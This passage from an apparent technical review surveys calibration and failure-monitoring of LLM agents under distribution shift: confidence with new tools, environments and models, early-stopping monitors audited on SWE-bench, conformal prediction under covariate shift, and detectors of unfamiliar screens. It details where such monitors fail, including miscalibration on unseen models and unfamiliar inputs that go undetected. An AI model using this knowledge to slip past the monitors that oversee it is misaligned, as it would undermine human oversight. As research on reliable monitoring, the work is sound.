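| Signal on GAIA | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-step token probability | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.607 |
| Calibrator from knowledge questions | 0.255 | 0.273 | 0.620 |
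| Calibrator from reasoning questions | 0.258 | 0.268 | 0.619 |
| Calibrator from all seven datasets, reduced | 0.118 | 0.245 | 0.647 |
| Calibrator trained on GAIA, reduced | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |

Fitting on seven datasets was clearly better than fitting on a narrower source, but less clearly better than fitting on GAIA. The calibrator trained on GAIA had a better Brier score and AUROC, although it trained on only about 130 runs at a time. With 165 tasks, the success rate alone has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so an ECE difference of 0.024 could easily be chance. The pooled calibrator's Brier score is also barely better than the 0.25 that comes from giving every run a 50% chance of success. These results are not enough to support the "universal reliability layer" that Zhang and colleagues hope for.

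The other seven datasets also test question answering with tools. An agent that answers a trivia question wrongly has made one mistake and can try again, but a shopping agent can find the right product, enter the right address and then order two units by accident. GAIA's tasks are closer to shopping, but they still end in an answer.

Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, studied agents that act, though only in text simulations. They used a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to carry out school science experiments in ScienceWorld and household chores in ALFWorld. To score a step, they let the agent continue from it several times and averaged the rewards. A conformal test then labeled the step as successful or failing, and the researchers trained a linear probe to predict that label from the model's activations. They report that successful and failing steps remained linearly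 separable outside the training distribution.

That is encouraging for discrimination, but they measured accuracy, not calibration. A probe that gives good steps 0.99 and bad ones 0.01 has the same accuracy as one that gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The labels also describe how the agent would do on average from a given step, which may differ from how the current run ends. The conformal test's limit on labeling errors may not hold for a new kind of task.

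### New tools

Using a tool can make an agent more confident in its wrong answers. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B. One answered from memory, one had a prompt that let it use a tool, and one had also been trained with reinforcement learning to use the tool well. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. The table shows each version's overall accuracy and its average stated confidence on the questions that all three got wrong.

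| Questions | Tool | Confidence when wrong: no tool | Prompted | Trained | Accuracy: no tool | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 | 16% | 34% | 43% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 | 19% | 22% | 27% |
| AIME 2024 | Python | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 | 12% | 4% | 18% |
| MATH-500 | Python | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 | 63% | 49% | 77% |

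Search raised confidence in wrong answers, and code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues found shifts in the same directions when they prompted a 72-billion-parameter model, though its confidence on Natural Questions rose only from 0.908 to 0.914.

One question was when Bombay became Mumbai. The search returned one passage dating the change to November 1995 and another dating it to March 1996. All three versions answered 1996, but the official answer was 1995. Their confidence was 80% from memory, 95% with search and 100% after training.

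Xuan and colleagues suggest that agents treat finding something as a sign that they are right. A search engine nearly always returns some text, whereas a faulty program often crashes, which warns the agent that something is wrong. They didn't test this explanation. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject, because the agents used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics.

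They describe the result as search harming calibration and code helping it. But confidence in wrong answers is only part of calibration. If a is accuracy, average confidence minus accuracy equals

$$(1-a)\,c_{\text{wrong}}-a\,(1-c_{\text{right}}),$$

where c with a subscript is the average confidence in wrong or right answers. The second term is probably small, because these agents were also very sure of their right answers. On Natural Questions, the first term was about 0.74 without a tool, 0.59 with prompted search and 0.54 with trained search. It fell because the agent made fewer mistakes. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.36 to 0.47 when the prompted agent got an interpreter, because it made more mistakes, and fell to 0.20 with training. These are rough estimates, but they match the ECE of 0.528 that Xuan and colleagues measured for the trained search agent on Natural Questions. So search probably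 improved overall calibration on those questions, even as it made the remaining errors harder to spot.

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents with a reward for both correctness and calibration. The reward resembles the proper scoring rewards for single answers, except that any right answer gets a higher reward than any wrong one, whatever the confidence. The agents searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018 during training, and the researchers then moved them to live web search without further training. This table compares them, on the same set of factual questions, with agents rewarded only for correct, properly formatted answers.

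| Model | Accuracy with calibration reward, local → live | ECE without it, local → live | ECE with it, local → live | AUROC without it, live | AUROC with it, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37% → 76% | 0.610 → 0.213 | 0.192 → 0.175 | 0.659 | 0.823 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42% → 85% | 0.287 → 0.140 | 0.106 → 0.034 | 0.825 | 0.765 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% → 71% | 0.441 → 0.204 | 0.150 → 0.176 | 0.831 | 0.790 |
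| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% → 84% | 0.268 → 0.107 | 0.158 → 0.070 | 0.732 | 0.803 |

All four agents trained with the calibration reward still had a lower ECE on live search than the ordinary agents. However, live search made the questions much easier, which by itself lowers ECE for an agent that is nearly always certain. The ordinary 3B agent's ECE fell by 0.40, and the advantage from calibration training on that model shrank from 0.42 to 0.04. On two of the four models, the calibration reward also made the ranking on live search worse. The test covers a move to a better tool, but the bigger danger is a move to a tool with which the agent fails more often.

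The agents were also tested on two much harder question sets, BrowseComp and WebWalkerQA, with a different collection of documents. ECE was between 0.62 and 0.87 without the calibration reward and between 0.02 and 0.09 with it. However, an agent that always stated 0% confidence would have done about as well as the agents trained with the reward, because its ECE would equal its accuracy. For the two models on the two sets, accuracy was 0.065, 0.108, 0.030 and 0.021, and the corresponding ECEs were 0.071, 0.094, 0.033 and 0.020. The trained agents' confidence did help distinguish correct from incorrect answers on BrowseComp, where AUROC was 0.75 and 0.71. On WebWalkerQA, AUROC was 0.50 and 0.54, which is close to chance.

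The trained agents also seem to use confidence mostly to mark answers as right or wrong, rather than to estimate a probability. For the 3B and 4B models, ECE and the Brier score are nearly identical on all three local test sets (both are 0.303 for the 3B model on Natural Questions), as happens when almost every stated confidence is 0% or 100%. On the Mumbai question, the trained agent searched twice, still answered March 1996, and gave that answer 0% confidence. That is a useful warning, but an operator who can review only a fifth of the runs would struggle to choose them using scores that are almost all 0% or 100%.

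Xuan and colleagues also report better calibration with the Python interpreter, but they trained a separate agent on mathematics for that test. The result therefore doesn't show whether an agent that learned to state its confidence correctly with a search engine would also do so with an interpreter.

### New environments

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to output, with each action in ALFWorld, the probability that the whole run would succeed. The reward compared each probability with the final outcome. ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on how the reward was defined, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

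Much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. About 20% of runs succeeded, but only 5.7% of steps belonged to a successful run, because failed runs took more steps. After training, the agent's average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. An agent that stated a confidence of 0.057 at every step would have a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

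Discrimination also improved, though less. AUROC over the first three steps of a run rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Hathidara then compared only attempts at the same task, to remove differences in difficulty. AUROC was then 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it, with no detectable gain, although only 7 to 13 tasks allowed this comparison. The agent had learned to recognize earlier in the run which tasks it would fail. In a check on 64 tasks, the untrained agent stated exactly 50% at the first step every time.

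The paper also describes "transfer" to a second environment, a set of text-based games called TextWorld, but Hathidara retrained the model there from the start with the same reward. The success rate rose from 15% to 26%. Among attempts at the same game, AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps. Hathidara couldn't tell whether the calibration reward caused this gain or whether the agent had only become more consistent about stating a confidence. A third experiment, in the simulated shop WebShop, was inconclusive because fewer than 2% of runs succeeded.

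Hathidara didn't test the ALFWorld-trained agent in either of the other environments. If its confidence mostly reflects a low success rate, it could easily be miscalibrated where the success rate is higher. If it kept stating about 0.1 in an environment where 60% of steps belong to successful runs, its ECE would be at least 0.5. That is higher than before training, and the agent would now be underconfident. Correcting for the changed success rate could remove much of that error, but only if someone knew the new rate.

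Hathidara also trained on recorded runs from each of the three environments separately. In ALFWorld and TextWorld, the trained confidence had a lower AUROC (0.68 and 0.72) than a simple regression that used only the step number and the length of the output (0.79 and 0.86). In WebShop, the trained confidence did better, with 0.85 against 0.80. Failed runs last longer, so a run that reaches step 40 is more likely to fail. A signal that relied on this pattern would be too pessimistic in a new environment where good runs also take 40 steps. After Hathidara removed what step number and output length could explain, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 in ALFWorld, 0.68 in TextWorld and 0.81 in WebShop, so it had picked up other information too.

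### New agents

Replacing or updating the model can break a confidence signal even if the environment stays the same. Before the model was trained on the recorded runs, average token entropy predicted success well in WebShop, with an AUROC of 0.81. After training, the AUROC fell to 0.43 in WebShop and from 0.67 to 0.40 in TextWorld. Training had made the model's token probabilities much more extreme, and in both environments the model was now somewhat more certain on steps from failing runs than on steps from successful ones. The WebShop figures are based on about 20 successful steps, but the TextWorld drop is based on more. A developer who fine-tuned an agent and kept its old entropy threshold would have sent the wrong runs to a person.

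When a model reviews code, how overconfident it is can also depend on which model wrote the code. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT rated patches from its own model 23 percentage points higher than patches from another family, while Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both reviewers were overconfident in every combination.

Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested a separate monitor that stops an agent's run once the outcome seems clear. One part of the monitor predicts success and the other predicts failure, both using decision trees based on features of the agent's behavior and text. The monitor stops the run as soon as either part's score reaches 0.95.

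Cao used public records of attempts by ten models at the same 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. In each test, Cao trained the monitor on some of the models and applied it unchanged to a model it hadn't seen. The calibration gap is the average score at the moment of stopping minus the share of predictions that came true. Cao also left out two models at a time and applied the same monitor to both, so differences in the monitor's training couldn't explain a difference between the two models.

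Most models differed little. After a correction for their different success rates, the median difference between two unseen models was 0.018 for predictions of success and 0.039 for predictions of failure. Two combinations of model and prediction had larger gaps. The monitor was overconfident by about 0.14 when it predicted success for GPT-5 mini and by about 0.11 when it predicted failure for Claude Opus 4.6. If the average score at stopping were 0.97, only 83% and 86% of these predictions would come true, and an operator who had accepted a 3% error rate would get about five times as many errors.

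Both gaps kept their direction when Cao changed the training models, resampled the tasks, split them in half and varied the stopping threshold. But these checks all reuse the same 500 or so runs per model, and a couple of the 20 combinations are likely to stand out by chance. As a better check, Cao repeated the analysis on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and didn't replicate either gap. For GPT-5 mini, the monitor never became confident enough to predict success, so the gap couldn't be measured. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap didn't meet the criterion Cao set in advance.

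The audit has a single author and uses existing records, but its design is careful. A threshold that works for several coding models will probably work for the next one on the same tasks, though a developer should still check it on the new model. The audit doesn't cover a new model on new tasks. All ten models had attempted the same 500 problems, so the monitor may have learned which problems were hard from the other models' attempts.

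### What a pooled AUROC can hide

A predictor can get a high AUROC just by recognizing hard tasks, as Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) show in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. In their example, the same agent attempted two tasks from the software project Django ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor gives every run of the easier task a 0.9 chance of success and every run of the harder one a 0.1 chance, without looking at the runs. There are 100 ways to pair a successful run with a failed one. The success has the higher score in 81 pairs, the two tie in 18, and the failure has the higher score in one. Ties count as half, so AUROC is 0.90. Among runs of the same task, it is 0.5 because their scores are all equal.

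AUROC over a whole benchmark is a weighted average of the two kinds of comparison:

$$A_{\text{pooled}}=w\,A_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{across}}.$$

Here w is the share of success-failure pairs in which the same agent attempted the same task. It is 18% in the Django example, but was less than 0.07% in the large collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined. The pooled AUROC for those collections therefore contains almost no information about how well a predictor distinguishes an agent's successful attempts at a task from its failed ones. A predictor that used only how often each agent failed each task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945, but its within-task AUROC was 0.500 because it gave the same score to all of an agent's attempts at a task.

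Real monitors, including published systems and probes on internal activations, had a within-task AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. AUROC improved later in the run and was higher for weaker agents. In simulations with a fixed token budget, stopping runs early became worthwhile only at an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93. Using the predictions to decide which tasks got more computation worked better than using them only to stop runs.

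This changes how to interpret several of the earlier results. Zhang and colleagues' calibrator still had an AUROC of 0.645 after the move from MMLU-Pro to HLE, but they appear to have used one run per question, so the score measures how well the calibrator separates easier questions from harder ones. Similarly, Hathidara analysed tasks and attempts separately and found that training on ALFWorld improved only the ranking of tasks, not the ranking of attempts.

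A monitor's knowledge of which tasks are hard may also transfer poorly to a new environment. Suppose a monitor has learned that, in the shop, orders to several addresses fail more often than single orders. Nobody places such orders on the airline's site, where the difficult cases might be connecting flights. The monitor's pooled AUROC could fall from 0.9 to 0.5 even if the agent is as capable as before. It could also stay high because the new site has a few obviously impossible tasks, even though the monitor cannot detect whether the booking in progress is going wrong.

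## Recalibrating for a new environment, and detecting that it is new

Developers who move an agent from a shopping site to an airline's site can correct its confidence. The corrections they can use depend on whether they have no data from the new site, a collection of its pages, or a set of runs with known outcomes. The agent can also try to recognize when a page is unlike its training data, and then stop or ask for help.

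### No data from the target

Developers with records from several older sites can check whether a score means the same thing at each. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, give the example of a classifier that assigns some patients a 90% chance of being ill. At one hospital 85% of those patients are ill, and at another 95% are. With equal numbers from each, the classifier looks perfectly calibrated on the pooled data. But it probably relies on something that differs between hospitals, such as the marks technicians put on X-rays, and its scores could be much further off at a third hospital.

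Wald and colleagues therefore ask for calibration within every source environment e:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y\mid f(X)=p,\;E=e\,]=p.$$

Confidence that is calibrated in each environment separately stays calibrated on any mixture of those environments, just as it does with familiar and unfamiliar pages. Zhang and colleagues' pooled run calibrator was not required to be calibrated on each dataset, so overconfidence on one could cancel underconfidence on another.

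Extending the result to an environment outside the mixture requires stronger assumptions. Wald and colleagues prove such a result for normally distributed features and a classifier that takes a weighted sum of them. Some features relate to the outcome in the same way everywhere, while others change between environments. If the classifier is calibrated in more than twice as many environments as there are changeable features, then, barring coincidences, it must give the changeable features zero weight, and it is calibrated in every environment of this type. If ten of the 48 features in Zhang and colleagues' calibrator were changeable, a developer would need at least 21 sites. The proof also assumes unlimited data from each environment. Finally, it assumes that the environment has no direct effect on the outcome, which is false if, for example, a discount button silently starts to submit orders.

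In practice, Wald and colleagues suggest three procedures. The simplest is to train several models and, among those that are accurate enough, pick the one with the lowest average ECE across the source environments. Another is to fit a single recalibration curve that minimizes the squared error in the worst environment. That can't repair the hospital example, where a score of 0.90 would have to become 0.85 in one hospital and 0.95 in the other. The most powerful procedure, CLOvE, fine-tunes the model itself with an added penalty for each environment,

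$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i-f_i)(c_j-f_j)\,k(f_i,f_j),$$

where m is the number of cases, f is the confidence, c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and k is larger when the two confidences are closer. If cases with similar confidence are mostly overconfident, their products are mostly positive and the penalty grows.

| Test, with ordinary training | No correction | Curve fitted to pooled data | Curve for the worst environment | CLOvE |
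|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor detection, unseen hospital | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| Land use from satellite images, worst unseen region | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |

These figures are accuracies, so they are only indirect evidence about calibration in the new places. The hospital result is also noisy, with a standard deviation of 14 points over four training runs without correction. The evidence on choosing between models comes from an artificial test in which the color of handwritten digits predicted the label in training, but the relationship was reversed afterwards. Across models trained in three different ways, average source ECE had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy after the reversal.

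### Unlabeled pages from the target

Pages from the new site are cheap to collect if nobody has to mark any outcomes. Importance weighting uses them to decide how much each old record should count. A record with input x gets the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

where q(x) is how common x is on the target and p(x) how common it is on the source.

For example, suppose 300 old clicks all had a confidence score of 0.8. Of the 200 on familiar pages, 180 succeeded, and of the 100 on unfamiliar pages, 60 did. On the new site only a third of pages are familiar, so familiar records get a weight of 0.5 and unfamiliar ones a weight of 2. The weighted success rate is (0.5 × 180 + 2 × 60) / (0.5 × 200 + 2 × 100), or 0.70. This is the correct rate for the new mix, and calculating it requires no labeled runs from the new site.

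Developers usually estimate the weights with a classifier that separates old pages from new ones, because real pages aren't labeled as familiar or unfamiliar. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of each and gives a page a probability c of coming from the new site, the page's weight is c/(1 − c). A page with c = 0.8 gets a weight of 4.

Weighting makes the records worth less. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

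$$\hat n=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which gives 200 for the 300 clicks above. If unfamiliar pages had made up 1% of the records and 90% of the target, three clicks would carry nine tenths of the weight, and the effective sample size would be about 3.7.

Weighting also can't cover pages that have no counterpart in the source. If 30% of the airline's pages are seat maps and the shop has none, the weighted average describes only the other 70%. The weights may also be unreliable when the classifier can tell every old page from every new one, because c is then close to 0 for all the old records and the weights depend on tiny differences between those values.

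Weighting also fails without warning under concept shift. If the discount button looks the same but does something different, every weight is 1, so the correction leaves the confidence unchanged.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that standard weighting assumes a target distribution that is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the source data. Agents can violate this assumption. If developers use old records to set the confidence below which an agent stops, that threshold affects which pages the agent reaches, so weights calculated beforehand may no longer fit.

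### Conformal prediction with weights

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, used the same weights to restore the guarantee of conformal prediction. Their method sets the error limit so that it covers 90% of the total weight instead of 90% of the cases, and it counts the new case as one with an infinite error. Past case i counts for

$$\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)+w(x)},$$

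and the new case, with input x, gets the remaining share.

If w(x) is more than a ninth of the sum of the old weights, the new case holds over 10% of the total weight. The limit is then infinite and the prediction set contains every possible answer. Such a set is useless to an operator, but it correctly reflects how little information the old records provide about the new case. With correct weights, the guarantee of 90% coverage holds whenever the relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged and the source includes every kind of input found in the target.

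Tibshirani and colleagues tested this weighting on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by NASA airfoils. They predicted the noise from five other measurements, aimed for 90% coverage, and created a covariate shift by resampling the test cases. Over 5,000 repetitions, average coverage was 90.2% without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised it to 90.8%, although coverage varied more between repetitions because the effective sample was smaller. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes the same loss of reliability. In the airfoil test, the researchers knew the correct weights because they had created the shift. A developer would have to estimate them, and errors in the estimates can reduce coverage.

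Estimation is easier if the new environment is a mixture of known ones. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a classifier to estimate the probability λₖ that an input comes from each known domain k. They then choose the lowest limit t for which

$$\sum_k \lambda_k\,\frac{m_k(t)}{n_k+1}\ge 0.9,$$

where nₖ is the number of calibration cases from domain k and mₖ(t) is how many of them have errors of at most t. Suppose there are 99 cases each from a shop and a calendar, and a certain limit covers 95 of the shop's cases and 80 of the calendar's. For an input that is 80% likely to be from the shop, the sum is 0.92 and the limit is high enough. At 50% the sum is 0.875, so the limit has to rise.

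The guarantee holds even with an imperfect domain classifier, as long as the classifier's probabilities are calibrated within every mixture the system might encounter. A second version averages the probabilities over a batch of target inputs and requires only those averages to be correct.

Wang, Bakman and colleagues simulated 100 mixtures of 26 groups of ImageNet classes, with a few groups dominating most of the mixtures. In one standard setup with a 90% coverage target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points between mixtures. The two versions of their method averaged 91.0% and 91.2%, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.6 points. All of these averages met the target, but far fewer mixtures fell well below it with their method.

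A third version, used for language models, needs no domain labels. It keeps the calibration cases most similar to the new one and gives the closest the most weight. The test used Llama-3-8B's answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA and school math problems from GSM8K, with GPT-4o judging which answers were false. The goal was to flag a chosen share of the false answers, whatever the mix of trivia and math. Ordinary conformal prediction and the new method both came close to that share on average, but the new method's results varied less from one mix to another.

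This test is easier than most deployments, because trivia and math problems are easy to tell apart. The third version also lacks a proof. The goal limits only the false answers that get through, so a method could meet it by flagging everything.

All three versions rely on the new cases coming from domains already on record. A domain classifier's probabilities have to add up to 1, so it might treat an airline's page as 70% shop and 30% calendar. The formula would produce a limit based on two sites that may have little to do with airlines.

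### Labeled runs from the target

Outcomes from the new site are the only one of these kinds of information that can reveal a concept shift. Suppose a developer makes 50 pilot runs there, the agent gives all of them a confidence of 0.80, and 30 succeed. The estimated success rate r is 0.60, and its approximate 95% interval is

$$0.60\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times0.40}{50}},$$

or about 0.46 to 0.74. The old confidence of 0.80 is clearly too high. But the developer can't tell whether it is too high by 6 points or by 34.

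The number of runs needed for a margin of error d is 1.96² r(1 − r)/d².

| Margin of error | Runs needed if the true rate is 80% | Runs needed if the true rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 93 |
| 5 points | 246 | 369 |

Those runs must all have the same confidence score. An agent that uses five different confidence levels would need five times as many runs for the same precision at each level. To avoid that, developers can fit a correction with one or two parameters to all the runs. The simplest correction adds the same offset to the log-odds of every score. Moving 0.80 to 0.60 requires an offset of −0.98, which would also move 0.90 to 0.77. Given the uncertainty in the pilot, the corrected value for 0.90 could be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.86.

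This offset is exactly right under label shift, where successful and failed runs each look the same on the new site as on the old one and only their proportions differ. The odds of success then change by the same factor at every score. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) handles both label shift and covariate shift with likelihood-ratio weights. If failed runs on the airline's site look different, for example because the agent confidently overlooks a baggage fee, a single offset will be wrong for some scores. Like Platt scaling, the offset also can't improve the ranking. The 50 pilot runs contain no evidence about ranking because they are all tied at 0.80.

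The calculation also treats the runs as independent, and runs on one website usually aren't. A broken login page can make all of them fail, and ten attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If runs come in groups of m, and the correlation between outcomes within a group is ρ, then n runs are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Five tasks with ten attempts each and a correlation of 0.3 give 50 runs the value of 13.5. The interval widens to between 0.34 and 0.86, so the pilot no longer rules out 0.80.

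The problem is worse for a developer who wants a correction for new websites in general, because all 50 runs then belong to one group. Even if the correlation between runs on the same site is only 0.1, the 50 runs provide about as much information as 8 independent runs, and adding more runs on that site could never raise that figure above 10. Runs on other sites would help much more.

A person or an automatic judge also has to label each run a success or failure. An automatic judge that mislabels 10% of successes and 10% of failures would turn a true success rate of 80% into a measured rate of 74%, and more runs wouldn't remove that error.

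### Recognizing unfamiliar screens

Even a small pilot takes time, and an agent may encounter a new program in the middle of a task. The agent can instead check each input against the training data and stop when the input looks too different. *GEM* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents such a detector for agents that operate phones, computers and browsers from screenshots.

GEM takes the agent's internal representation of each training screenshot and its instruction, finds the center of these representations, and measures each one's distance from it. The distances tend to form clusters, so GEM fits several bell curves to them. A new screen counts as familiar if its distance falls within three standard deviations of the mean of any curve. Otherwise the agent stops and alerts the user. The check adds 0.05 seconds per step.

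Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on AITZ, a collection of tasks from more than 70 Android apps. They treated AITZ's test screens as familiar and every screen in eight other datasets as unfamiliar. The table shows the share of all screens that each method misclassified.

| Unfamiliar dataset | Platform | GEM | Best of five earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl | Phone | 0.6% | 21.8% |
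| OS-Kairos | Phone | 0% | 22.6% |
| Meta-GUI | Phone | 0% | 23.4% |
| ScreenSpot-Mobile | Phone | 0% | 34.5% |
| Omniact-Desktop | Computer | 10.5% | 8.9% |
| ScreenSpot-Desktop | Computer | 3.1% | 53.5% |
| Omniact-Web | Browser | 0% | 14.0% |
| ScreenSpot-Web | Browser | 0% | 25.2% |

The desktop figures make GEM look better than it is, because familiar screens far outnumbered unfamiliar ones in those tests. Accepting an unfamiliar screen is the error that matters most for safety, and the precision and recall that Wu and colleagues report imply that GEM accepted more than 40% of the unfamiliar screens in each desktop dataset, along with all the familiar ones.

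The perfect scores also warrant caution because different teams collected these datasets, so the screenshots may differ in size and the instructions in wording for reasons unrelated to the software. AndroidControl covers 833 apps. If any of them also appear in AITZ, GEM still flagged nearly all of their AITZ screens as unfamiliar. Holding out some apps from within AITZ would have been a better test of whether GEM recognizes new software.

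GEM's success also depended on the model. With five models, accuracy was between 83% and 100% on every platform. With four others, it was about 30% on phones. The training data for two of those four included most of the phone datasets, so the screens weren't really new to them.

The agent's uncertainty, measured as the entropy of its outputs, was poor at separating familiar from unfamiliar screens. Its AUROC was 0.67 on phones and 0.57 on computers and in browsers.

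### Uncertainty scores on unfamiliar patients

Uncertainty estimates failed in a similar way on hospital records. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained networks to predict from the first 48 hours of intensive care whether a patient would die in hospital. They left groups such as emergency admissions or patients with epilepsy out of training, then checked whether the networks were less certain about those patients. The uncertainty methods they tested included temperature scaling, dropout, variational inference and three kinds of ensemble.

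In the larger set of tests on records from a Boston hospital, every method failed to flag the unfamiliar groups except newborns, whose records differed most from the rest. When Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one measurement by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, most of the networks became more certain as the value grew more extreme, which fits the proof about ReLU networks far from their training data. Two simple models of what normal records look like did better on the extreme values but also missed many of the patient groups.

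Emergency admissions were the most worrying case, because the uncertainty scores were barely better than chance at detecting that these patients were new, and the networks also predicted their deaths less well, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74 compared with about 0.84 for patients in general. Ensembles did well on distorted photographs in Ovadia and colleagues' benchmark, but Ulmer and colleagues argue that such robustness doesn't mean a model can detect a shift.

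### Why novelty isn't failure

A detector like GEM estimates whether an input is rare in the training data, not whether the agent will fail on it. An agent can succeed on a rare input and can also fail on a common one.

| | Agent usually succeeds | Agent usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Page looks familiar | An ordinary order at the shop | The discount button that now submits the order |
| Page looks new | A redesigned shop with the same steps | An airline site with a late baggage fee |

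Ulmer and colleagues found a case where new data was harmless. The Boston records and a second set from hospitals across the United States were almost completely separate when plotted together, yet networks trained on either set predicted deaths well on the other. Within AITZ, Wu and colleagues even found that the agent tended to choose the right action more often on screens far from the center. They suggest that the model is less likely to confuse these screens with others.

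Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and gets 90% of 800 familiar steps right and 80% of 200 new ones. A perfect novelty detector would stop the agent 200 times, and 160 of those stops would interrupt a correct action. The detector would catch 40 of the 120 mistakes and miss the 80 on familiar steps. An operator might still accept this for payments or deletions, where one mistake can do more harm than many interruptions.

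An agent may lose less by asking for help than by stopping. On a mixture of AITZ and OS-Kairos, Wu and colleagues' agent chose the right action in 49.4% of steps on its own and in 58.8% when it passed GPT-4o the screens that the GEM detector flagged. Part of that gain may come from using a stronger model, which might have helped on familiar screens too. A comparison with passing GPT-4o the same number of randomly chosen steps would show how much the detector contributed.

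These tests used recorded screens, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge a gap between them and real use. In a live run, false alarms accumulate over the steps of a task. Researchers often compare detectors at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. If false alarms were independent, an agent using that threshold would complete only about 5% of 60-step tasks on familiar sites without a false alarm. Accepting 99% would raise that to 55%. In practice, alarms probably cluster because neighboring screens look alike, so they would interrupt fewer runs than if they were independent. On a new site, the same clustering means the detector could raise an alarm at almost every step, so the agent would do better to ask once about the site than about each page.
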